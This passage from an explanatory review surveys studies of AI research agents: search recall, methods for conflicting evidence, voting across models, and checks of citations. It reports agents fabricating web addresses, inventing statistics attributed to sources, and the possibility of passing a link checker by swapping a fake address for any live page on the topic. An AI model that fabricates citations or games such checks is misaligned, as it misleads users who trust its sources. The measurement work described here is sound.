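The available trials test whole search systems, so they don't show how much an opposing query or a diversified list contributes. They do show how far these systems are from reading everything. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave seven deep research agents the topics of 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models and checked how many of the 3,815 papers cited by the surveys' expert authors each agent found. Recall is the share of those papers that an agent found, and precision is the share of the papers it found that the experts had cited.

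| Agent | Recall | Precision | Expert papers found per survey (of about 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 20.9% | 29.3% | 11.1 |
| Gemini | 15.2% | 18.9% | 8.1 |
| Grok | 12.8% | 29.4% | 6.8 |
| Perplexity | 6.6% | 7.5% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek | 4.6% | 14.3% | 2.4 |
| Qwen | 4.4% | 7.8% | 2.3 |
| Doubao | 3.2% | 3.8% | 1.7 |

When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with three newer agents, the highest recall was 25.1%. The newer agents gained mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision. *WisPaper* (2025), which describes a scholarly search engine that checks each paper against stated criteria, reports a recall of 22.3% on the same test, barely above o3's result. The search engine's developers ran that trial themselves.

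An agent with a 21% chance of finding each of three dissenting papers will miss all three about half the time.

The low figures probably overstate the failure, because the papers that experts cite are an imperfect answer key. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* points out that people also cite papers for reasons other than topic, such as to credit software. An agent could also find good papers that the experts left out. In 119 of the 504 runs in *TaxoBench*, the agent found the expert survey itself. This earned no credit because a survey doesn't cite itself, but reading the survey may help an assistant describe a field more than finding another ten of its references would.

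A longer search had higher recall on a different test. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reached 64.8% recall with an average of 64 tool calls and about 1,095 candidate papers per query, which the assistant still has to sort through. At that recall, an agent would miss all three dissenting papers only about 4% of the time, if they are as easy to find as the rest. The two tests use different questions and answer keys, so the gap between 21% and 65% doesn't measure progress.

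Recall was lower on queries that limited scope. *ScholarQuest* suggests that models may treat exclusion terms as search terms. A model that does this would search for sleep clinics when asked for supplement trials "excluding patients of sleep clinics". Stating inclusion rules therefore helps only if the assistant applies them again when it checks the papers it has found.

### A separate reader for each document

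Wider retrieval brings in sources that conflict, and models often report only the majority view among the documents they are given. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, tried to prevent this with a method called MADAM-RAG, in which no model instance sees the whole pile at first. It works as follows:

1. The system gives each document to a separate instance of the same language model, which answers the question from that document alone.
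2. Another instance, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. Each reader sees the aggregator's answer and explanation, looks at its own document again, and keeps or changes its answer.
4. The aggregator combines the answers again. The process stops when no reader changes its answer, or after three rounds.

Suppose someone asks when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third contains a planted error, 1998. The right response gives the first two dates, says which man each belongs to, and leaves out 1998. A model reading all the documents at once might drop the professor because only one mentions him. In MADAM-RAG, one reader sees only the professor's document, so his date reaches the aggregator.

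Wang and colleagues built a test set, RAMDocs, with 500 such questions. Each question has one to three valid answers, and each valid answer has one to three supporting documents. For each question, they added up to two documents with a false answer and up to two irrelevant or low-quality ones. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one. They also used two existing sets, AmbigDocs, which has ambiguous questions with several valid answers, and FaithEval, which has questions with one right answer and some false documents.

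| Model | Test set | All documents in one prompt | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | FaithEval | 27.3% | 43.1% |
| | AmbigDocs | 54.2% | 58.2% |
| | RAMDocs | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | FaithEval | 38.5% | 57.7% |
| | AmbigDocs | 41.2% | 52.7% |
| | RAMDocs | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | FaithEval | 21.0% | 38.5% |
| | AmbigDocs | 51.5% | 63.0% |
| | RAMDocs | 25.0% | 28.0% |

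The gains are large on FaithEval, where the task is to reject a false answer, and small on RAMDocs, where the model must reject false answers and keep several true ones. Llama's gain of 1.8 points on RAMDocs is nine questions out of 500 and could be chance. Even in the best RAMDocs result, about two responses in three left out a valid answer or included a false one.

A smaller experiment is closer to the problem of overlooked dissent. Wang and colleagues took 200 questions with two correct answers, and gave one answer a single supporting document while raising the number supporting the other from one to three. When all the documents were in one prompt, accuracy fell by up to 8%, because the model more often left out the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG's accuracy stayed steadier. It gave less protection against repeated falsehoods, and also got worse when the researchers added one to three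 documents supporting the same false answer, though it remained the best of the methods tested.

Much of the improvement came from the aggregator. With Llama, it added 19 percentage points on FaithEval, while further rounds of debate added about 5. Responses produced with the aggregator contained fewer false answers but also missed slightly more valid ones. Wang and colleagues argue that a false answer does more harm than a missing one. That is reasonable for a date of birth, but when the question is whether a field agrees, it is more important to avoid leaving out a valid minority view.

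MADAM-RAG doesn't search, since the researchers supplied all the documents. The documents disagreed because of shared names and planted errors, not because trials had different results. If ten documents were copies of one report, ten readers would each argue for it unless the system had already removed the copies.

### Counting contradiction as uncertainty

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) notes that retrieving more passages can't fully resolve conflicts between sources, because it can also bring in more contradictions. The paper's system measures how much the passages conflict before the main model writes anything.

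A small model reads each passage, identifies which answer it supports and scores the strength of the evidence. The program converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, with one share for each possible answer and the rest for uncertainty. It then combines the shares across passages and gives the result to a larger model, which answers directly, explains the disagreement or declines to answer.

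Suppose one passage supports "the supplement works" with a weight of 0.8 and leaves 0.2 uncertain, while another supports "it doesn't work" with the same weights. The conflict between them is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Dempster's rule, the classical formula for combining such weights, discards the conflict and rescales what is left, so the combined uncertainty is 0.04/0.36, or 11%, which is lower than the 20% for either passage alone. EVIDENTIALRAG has a setting for how much of the conflict to count as uncertainty. Counting all of it gives an uncertainty of 0.04 + 0.64, or 68%.

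On ambiguous questions from a public test set, the system gave unsupported answers an estimated 34.8% of the time, compared with 45.3% for an earlier method that tries to correct poor retrieval. Its score for resolving conflicts rose from 35.2% to 51.2%, so it still failed on nearly half of them. Some of the fall in unsupported answers may come from the system declining to answer more often.

The formula also treats every passage as separate evidence. If two passages each support "the supplement works" with a weight of 0.8, the combined uncertainty falls to 4%, even if the second is a reworded press release about the first. Hossain and colleagues merge differently worded versions of an answer so that they don't look like a conflict. This is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the passages share an origin.

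### Asking one model many times

The second remedy uses the same sources but samples several answers. In self-consistency, a program asks one model the same question many times and keeps the most common answer. The temperature has to be above 0 for the answers to vary much, but lower temperatures kept summaries closer to their sources.

Voting removes errors that vary randomly between attempts. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly each time. If the attempts are independent, the majority of 25 answers is right about 85% of the time. But if the chance is 40%, the majority is right only about 15% of the time. Voting selects the model's most common answer, so it improves accuracy on questions where that answer is right and reduces it where that answer is wrong.

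*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined how well a model's agreement with itself predicts a correct answer. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computing course collected 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1, with 50 answers per question each time. One question set was GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions with four options.

| Model (GPQA Diamond) | Average agreement with itself | Majority answer correct |
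|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% |

On average, 89% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed with each other, yet the majority answer was right only 48% of the time. The largest model gave the most consistent answers, but they were no more accurate than the mini version's.

In 77% of cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched. The majority answer was right in 52% of these cases, and the figures imply that it was right in about 35% of the rest. High agreement therefore makes an answer somewhat more likely to be right, but not nearly enough to justify trusting it.

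Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer stayed the same for only 35% of them. The answer key may also be wrong for some questions. The participants didn't record which version of each model they used, but Ding's small rerun with a known version also gave agreement of 0.89 and 48% accuracy.

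GPT-4.1 is an old model by late 2026, but Ding also tested three Claude models on 48 of the questions, with ten answers each. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the most consistent answers, with an agreement of 0.94, and was right 58% of the time, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 63%. With only 48 questions, the accuracy gap is too small to rank the two models, but the results show that a newer model can also be consistent and wrong.

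### Polling several models

Asking different models might be safer than asking one model repeatedly if their errors cancel. Douven (2026) explains in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that cancelling requires weakly correlated errors and that a wide spread of answers isn't enough. Five models can give varied answers and still tend to be wrong in the same direction.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested both kinds of polling on questions with two possible answers. They drew 25 answers per question from each of five open models, which takes 25 times the compute of asking once. The table compares a single answer with the majority of 25 on 100 general factual questions and on 35 expert-level questions.

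| Model | Factual, one answer | Factual, majority of 25 | Expert, one answer | Expert, majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.1% | 61.0% | 27.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0% | 79.9% | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1% | 80.0% | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 77.0% | 28.2% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% | 69.9% | 21.4% | 20.2% |

GPT-OSS-20B gained about six points on the factual questions. Most of the other changes were close to zero, and three of the five models did slightly worse on the expert questions. Guessing would score 50% on those, so something about them drew the models to the wrong answer. Pooling all five models for 125 votes per question didn't reliably help, nor did giving more weight to confident answers. With so few questions, the margins of error are around nine points or more, so the experiment rules out a large and dependable benefit but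 not a small one.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues then asked models to choose A, B, C or D after reading a string of random characters. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more than chance would predict, with correlations of up to 0.35. If errors on real questions were that strongly correlated, the formula for dependent sources implies that any number of models would provide no more evidence than about three independent ones.

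Models from different companies share errors on real questions too. Ding found 14 science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about five expected by chance. With Claude Opus 4.7 the overlap was 6 out of 12, which was not statistically significant.

### Where agreement does help

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement between different models to choose among 12 candidate answers to each question, with no outside check. This method beat self-consistency on all seven benchmarks, by between 0.5 and 20 percentage points, and the paper attributes the gain to less correlated errors. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues therefore seem to go too far in concluding that polling works in mathematics only because a program can check the answers.

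Other methods use agreement among answers without simply following the majority. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026) compares lines of reasoning where they diverge, and reports accuracy up to five points higher than a majority vote. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) used questions with known answers to train a program to pick among the answers of three small models. The program based its choice on how similar the answers were, how sound the reasoning looked and how reliable each model had been. It was right 60.3% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for a majority vote.

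The trained program was also better calibrated than the best single model. At stated confidences between 80% and 90%, the single model was right about 65% of the time and the program about 78%. The program's Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, was about 10% lower.

These results need to be replicated. In one of Kallem's examples, two models give a cautious answer about vaccines and are outnumbered by the others, which is impossible with three models. The program also depends on training questions with known answers, and a research assistant has few of those on topics where experts still disagree.

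Agreement was most informative about whether references exist. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for scholarly references and looked them up in three databases. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of titles that two models gave and 95.6% of titles from three or more. (A later passage in the paper gives 91.8% for exactly three.) The share for three or more is 5.8 times the share for one, but this ratio exaggerates what a user would gain because its baseline is references that no other model produced. Across all ten models, about 58% of the references were real.

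The method works because an invented title can take countless forms, and two models are unlikely to invent the same one. But "Do experts agree that the supplement works?" is much closer to a yes-or-no question, where models that err must agree because there is only one wrong answer.

A real reference may still fail to support the sentence that cites it. Keeping only the references that several models produce could also narrow the range of papers cited. The real works in Naser's data had a median of between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model, whereas the typical paper in those fields had between 50 and 100. A little-known trial with a contrary result would probably be among the first papers excluded. Alemohammad and colleagues found a similar shared preference when models chose from a fixed list of papers.

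### Twenty-five answers from one trial

Suppose an assistant has read only the report of the supplement trial and answers "yes, it works" 25 times. The answers add no more evidence than copies of the report would, because the model would produce them just as often from that report if the supplement were useless. If five models read the same report and agreed, that would show that the report is easy to read as favourable, but not what the unread trials found.

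A model may, however, also draw on what it learned in training, which could include other trials. Its answers would then reflect some evidence from outside the report, but nobody could tell how much, and models trained on similar text would repeat much of the same material.

Disagreement between answers is easier to interpret than agreement. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong or incomplete, whatever the models have in common. If they come from the same document, the document may be ambiguous, or its evidence may be too thin to settle the question. If an assistant calls a trial conclusive in 14 runs and inconclusive in 11, the user should read the trial itself.

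When each run does its own search, the answers can also differ because the searches returned different sources. This may be why Consensus described the evidence on acetaminophen in pregnancy in different ways.

Agreement and disagreement among answers can also help a system decide which questions need more work. In a simulation on the collected answers, Ding found that stopping as soon as a model's answers agreed used 60% fewer samples without raising the error rate. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest asking a model to predict what other models will answer and using the prediction to flag risky questions for a search. Models are better at making this prediction than at judging what is true.

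Repeated runs can also widen retrieval if the assistant pools the sources instead of the conclusions. The commercial agent whose citations barely overlapped between runs collected far more pages over ten runs than in any single run. Ten favourable reports from that agent would still be a poor measure of agreement in the field. But once the assistant has removed duplicates and traced each page to its underlying study, the pooled pages could show how many separate trials exist and what they found.

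## Trials of citation checking

Even if an assistant has pooled its sources and counted the separate trials, its answer can contain sentences that those sources don't support. Developers increasingly look for such sentences with programs that open the cited pages and compare them with the answer. There are four things to check, and each matters only if the citation has passed the earlier checks. The table applies these checks to the sentence "Experts agree that the supplement improves sleep", which links to the report of the trial with 120 adults.

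| Check | What would pass | Supplement example |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | The link leads to a real document | Pass: the trial report is online |
| It is on the topic | The document deals with the subject of the sentence | Pass: it is about the supplement and sleep |
| It supports the finding | The document reports the result | Pass: sleep improved in the trial |
| It supports the claim's scope | The document covers as many people, studies or experts as the sentence does | Fail: nobody asked any experts |

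A program can make the first check without reading the page, and the second takes only a rough comparison of subjects. The third requires a model to find the passage that gives the result. The fourth is harder because it requires knowing what kind of document is cited and what other evidence exists, and the document may not contain that information.

Most automated checks merge the last two into one question, whether the source supports the statement. A judge could answer yes, because the trial found better sleep, or no, because the report doesn't mention what experts think. The answer depends largely on the judge's instructions. DeepTRACE's citation scores are ambiguous in the same way because they reduce "partial" support to yes or no.

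### Links to pages that never existed

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) made the first check on about 23,000 web addresses from ten systems. They requested each page and, if it failed to open, looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they classed the address as stale, meaning that the page had existed but gone offline. Otherwise, they classed it as fabricated. The table shows five of the ten systems.

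| System | Addresses | Failed to open | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The share of cited web addresses that were fabricated ranged from 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13% for Gemini's deep research agent. The Gemini agent cited 113 addresses per report, so about 15 per report were fabricated on average.

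Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents fabricate web addresses more often than simpler search assistants (10.7% against 4.8%). But they tested only two such agents, and Gemini supplied nearly three quarters of the addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the search assistants' average, so the difference may be specific to Gemini.

They also call their rates lower bounds, which is doubtful. The archive never saved some real pages, and the method counts any of these that have since gone offline as fabricated. The true rates could therefore be higher or lower than reported.

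Rao and colleagues gave three models a program called urlhealth, which labels a web address as live, dead, probably fabricated or impossible to classify. The models answered 435 expert-written questions and could test and replace their links over several rounds. The share of links that failed to open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

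Those figures may be slightly too good. Another table in the paper lists 2.4% of GPT-5.1's addresses as dead or probably fabricated, perhaps because that table includes addresses the model proposed and then dropped. The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of these unclassified addresses in a real browser, 11% were dead.

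A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, gained much less. It ran the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were not live.

urlhealth would pass the supplement sentence, because the link to the trial works. The experiment also measured only whether links worked, not whether the replacement pages supported the sentences. A model could pass by swapping a fabricated address for any live page on the topic.

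Rao and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Wu and colleagues (2025), *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. By their account, the study found that 40% to 70% of web addresses were valid when models answered without retrieval, and concluded that models with retrieval avoid inventing addresses. The newer results contradict that conclusion, because some addresses were still invented even though all ten systems could search. A test of whether medical links are valid would also pass a claim that "experts agree" if it cited a working link to one trial.

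### Comparing statements with the cited pages

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ReportBench*, went on to the third check. They chose 100 published survey papers, which review the research on a topic, and used a language model to write a request for each one that the survey would answer. In July 2025 they gave these requests to two deep research agents and four models with search tools, and told them not to cite the survey itself.

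GPT-4o then checked the reports by listing every sentence with a citation, searching the cited page for supporting content, and judging whether that content "faithfully supports the claim". The cited statements passed 78.9% of the time for OpenAI's agent, 72.9% for Gemini's and 31.4% for OpenAI's o3 model with search tools. OpenAI's agent averaged 88 cited statements per report, so about 19 per report failed.

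In one failure, the agent credited "Kulkarni" and others with a way of training models to write database queries. The cited paper described the method, but nobody called Kulkarni was among its authors. Comparing the citation with the paper revealed the error.

It is unclear whether the check would catch "experts agree". The instructions don't cover scope, so GPT-4o could pass the sentence because the trial supports the finding, or reject it because the trial isn't evidence of what experts think. The second step makes a pass more likely because it extracts only supporting content. The extract may include the improvement in sleep but omit that the trial had 120 participants from one sleep clinic.

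A judge strict enough to reject "experts agree" could also reject accurate summaries, because the program compares a sentence with each cited page separately. For example, "Three trials found an improvement" might cite three trial reports, none of which shows by itself that there were three trials.

Claims of consensus without a citation could go unchecked. Li and colleagues had two Gemini models look up uncited statements on the web and vote on whether they were true, but their instructions for collecting these statements excluded analysis, "vague or general statements" and universally accepted facts. "Experts agree that the supplement improves sleep" could fall into any of these categories. If it were included, the models would judge whether it was true, not whether the assistant had evidence for it.

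An average over all statements also gives little weight to the most important ones. Suppose a report has 88 cited statements, including two false claims of consensus, one of which is its main conclusion. Catching both would lower the share of statements that pass the check by only 2.3 percentage points.

### Finding the part of an agent that made the error

A pass rate doesn't show how an error got into a report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through three open-source deep research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each system, searcher programs condense web pages, researcher programs write notes from the results, and an orchestrator program directs the work and assembles the report.

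The method starts from a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support:

1. A judge model compares the sentence with the material that the last program received.
2. If the sentence goes beyond that material or mishandles its citations, the last program made the error.
3. Otherwise, the judge follows the supporting passage back to the program that wrote it and repeats the comparison there.

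The error can be a hallucination, here meaning that the program's input doesn't support the sentence. The program may also have relied on uncited material, dropped a citation or cited only some of the sources it used. GPT-5 mini was the judge, and it agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

Hirsch and colleagues ran this test on 20 questions. Searchers that condensed one page at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the passages tested. AI-Q's searcher also summarised several pages together, and 62% of the sampled sentences in these summaries had mistakes, as did 71% of those in its researchers' notes. This suggests that combining documents is riskier than summarising one, although different models did the work, which could explain part of the gap.

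In AI-Q's final reports, 85% of the errors began with the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation errors. TrajectoryKit used a much smaller model, and most of its errors were hallucinations, often invented statistics attributed to a source.

Two changes to AI-Q were tested on 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the web pages instead of the researchers' notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. The share of sentences whose citations supported them rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the extracts and to 69.6% with the instruction. The standard errors are between 3 and 4 percentage points, so the gains could be partly due to chance.

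The extracts might also help with overgeneralisation, since text copied from a trial report is more likely than a note about the trial to keep a detail like "in 120 adults". Hirsch and colleagues didn't count errors of scope separately, so their results don't show whether the extracts reduced them.

Their judge had two sets of instructions, which could treat "experts agree" differently. When it looked for supporting passages, every factual claim in a sentence needed support. By that standard, the sentence is a hallucination, and the trace would show which program had added "experts agree". But the judge used a looser definition to decide which sentences in the final report to trace, counting a sentence as "fully supported" if most of its information was. The trial covers the supplement and the improvement in sleep, so the sentence could pass and never be traced.

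The stricter standard also has a gap, because it does not test whether a program's input is true. If a news article claims that experts agree, a program that repeats the claim has made no error under this standard.

### Records that link contrary evidence

None of these checks would detect that an assistant had found a contrary trial and left it out, because they compare each sentence only with its own citations. Rasheed and colleagues propose that agents keep a record for every claim, with links to the evidence for and against it. The record lists the sources with extracts, the reasoning steps and the final claims. Each link has a label, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and supporting links also have a strength from 0 to 1.

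They propose four scores for such records. One is the share of claims that a reader can trace back to sources, and another is the share of citations whose source is strong enough support for the claim. A third is the time an expert needs to verify a claim. The score that bears most directly on consensus is contradiction transparency:

contradiction transparency = conflicts reported / conflicts among the sources

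Here a conflict is a pair of sources that contradict each other. If an assistant has three trials that favour a supplement and two that found no effect, there are 3 × 2 = 6 conflicts. An answer that mentions only the favourable trials scores 0, and one that fully reports the disagreement scores 1.

But if the assistant has found only one trial, there are no pairs, so the score is 0/0, which is undefined. The citation score would then have to catch "experts agree". It could, because a trial report doesn't imply anything about what experts believe, but a model would still have to recognise this.

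The proposed record also has no way to mark one source as a copy of another, because its links cannot point to sources. Nine copies of one favourable trial would therefore raise the number of conflicts from 6 to 24 without any new disagreement.

Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the scores with a worked example of four sources and three claims, one of which is that a certain method is preferred "for all factual tasks". The contradiction transparency score is 0 when the agent hides the conflicts and 1 when it reports them. The example shows how the score changes, but not whether an agent can fill in such a record correctly.

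MS-Agent's notes already include a field for contradicting evidence. Hirsch and colleagues tested the system as a whole and found that citations supported only 28.5% of the sentences that needed them. They didn't compare its performance with and without the field, so the field's effect is unknown.

Wang and colleagues, who surveyed ways to trace what an agent did, recommend recording contradictions and add a label for evidence that invalidates a claim. None of the 26 benchmarks they catalogue tests the complete chain from evidence to answer. They warn that they did not search exhaustively, so a suitable test may exist elsewhere.

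### A check of scope

The check below is derived from the calculations and experiments described so far and has not been tested. It applies only to sentences about what experts believe, what studies show or what the evidence as a whole supports.

1. Does a cited source itself describe the body of evidence or the views of experts?
2. If not, how many independent sources stand behind the claim?
3. Did the assistant look for contrary evidence, and what did it find?

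A sound, recent systematic review can settle the first question for a claim about the evidence. A claim about what experts think needs a survey, though a guideline can partly support it. A news article's statement that experts agree doesn't count unless it is based on a survey or guideline that the assistant can check.

The second question is who gathered the data. The trial report, the press release and the eight news articles about the supplement count as one source. Two trials that used the same flawed questionnaire count as somewhere between one and two. To answer the third question, the checker can check the assistant's search log for queries such as "supplement has no effect on sleep". If the assistant ran no such query, favourable results are weak evidence of agreement.

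The answers limit how wide the claim can be.

| What the assistant has | Widest claim it can make |
|---|---|
| One trial, its press release and eight news articles | "One trial of 120 adults found that the supplement improved sleep." |
| Three independent favourable trials, with no search for contrary results | "Three trials found that the supplement improved sleep." |
| Ten independent favourable trials, and a search for contrary results that found none | "All ten trials we found favour the supplement, and a search for contrary results found none." |
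| A sound, recent review of forty trials that favours the supplement | "The evidence as a whole favours the supplement." |
| A representative survey in which most sleep specialists said that it works | "Most sleep specialists believe that the supplement works." |

Only the survey supports a claim about experts.

The check should also let an assistant write that scientists agree that smoking causes lung cancer. Reviews and expert assessments already document that agreement, even if a search finds a few dissenters.

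Even with the check, assistants often can't tell who gathered the data, and no search will find unpublished trials. A model that runs the check may also accept the same misleading page as the model that wrote the answer. This may have happened in the claim-by-claim reviews of reports with planted conclusions.

To test the check, researchers would need questions on which they know both what experts believe and which sources the assistant has read. They would count the false claims of consensus that the check lets through and the correct ones that it removes. Both counts are needed because an assistant that never mentioned experts would make no false claims of consensus but would also omit every correct one.

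### How readers use visible sources

Readers can check citations themselves, but many don't. In an August 2024 experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI system (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI.

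| What participants saw | AI answer right | AI answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without sources, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This is probably because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible.

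Adding sources to a bare answer made participants more likely to agree with it when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. But they still agreed with wrong answers about 68% of the time when the answers had sources, and 77% of the time when they also had an explanation.

Most participants (189 of the 308) never opened a link. Participants opened at least one link in 26% of the answers with sources. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study of an AI search tool in which people also rarely opened the links.

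When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Opening the links may not account for the whole difference, because more careful people may be more likely both to open links and to answer correctly.

Sources also made participants more confident in their own answers, including when the AI was wrong. In those cases, their average confidence was 4.9 out of 7 without sources and 5.4 with them. Some said the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

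Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues observed 16 people using ChatGPT. Broken links made some of them less confident, including one who found that some links didn't open or weren't relevant. A model that uses urlhealth to find and replace broken links could remove a warning sign that readers notice, even if the new page supports the sentence no better.

Each question in the main experiment had two possible answers, and the links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so a participant who opened one could often discover that the answer was wrong. But someone who opened the trial report cited for "experts agree that the supplement improves sleep" would notice the error only if they were looking for evidence that experts agree.
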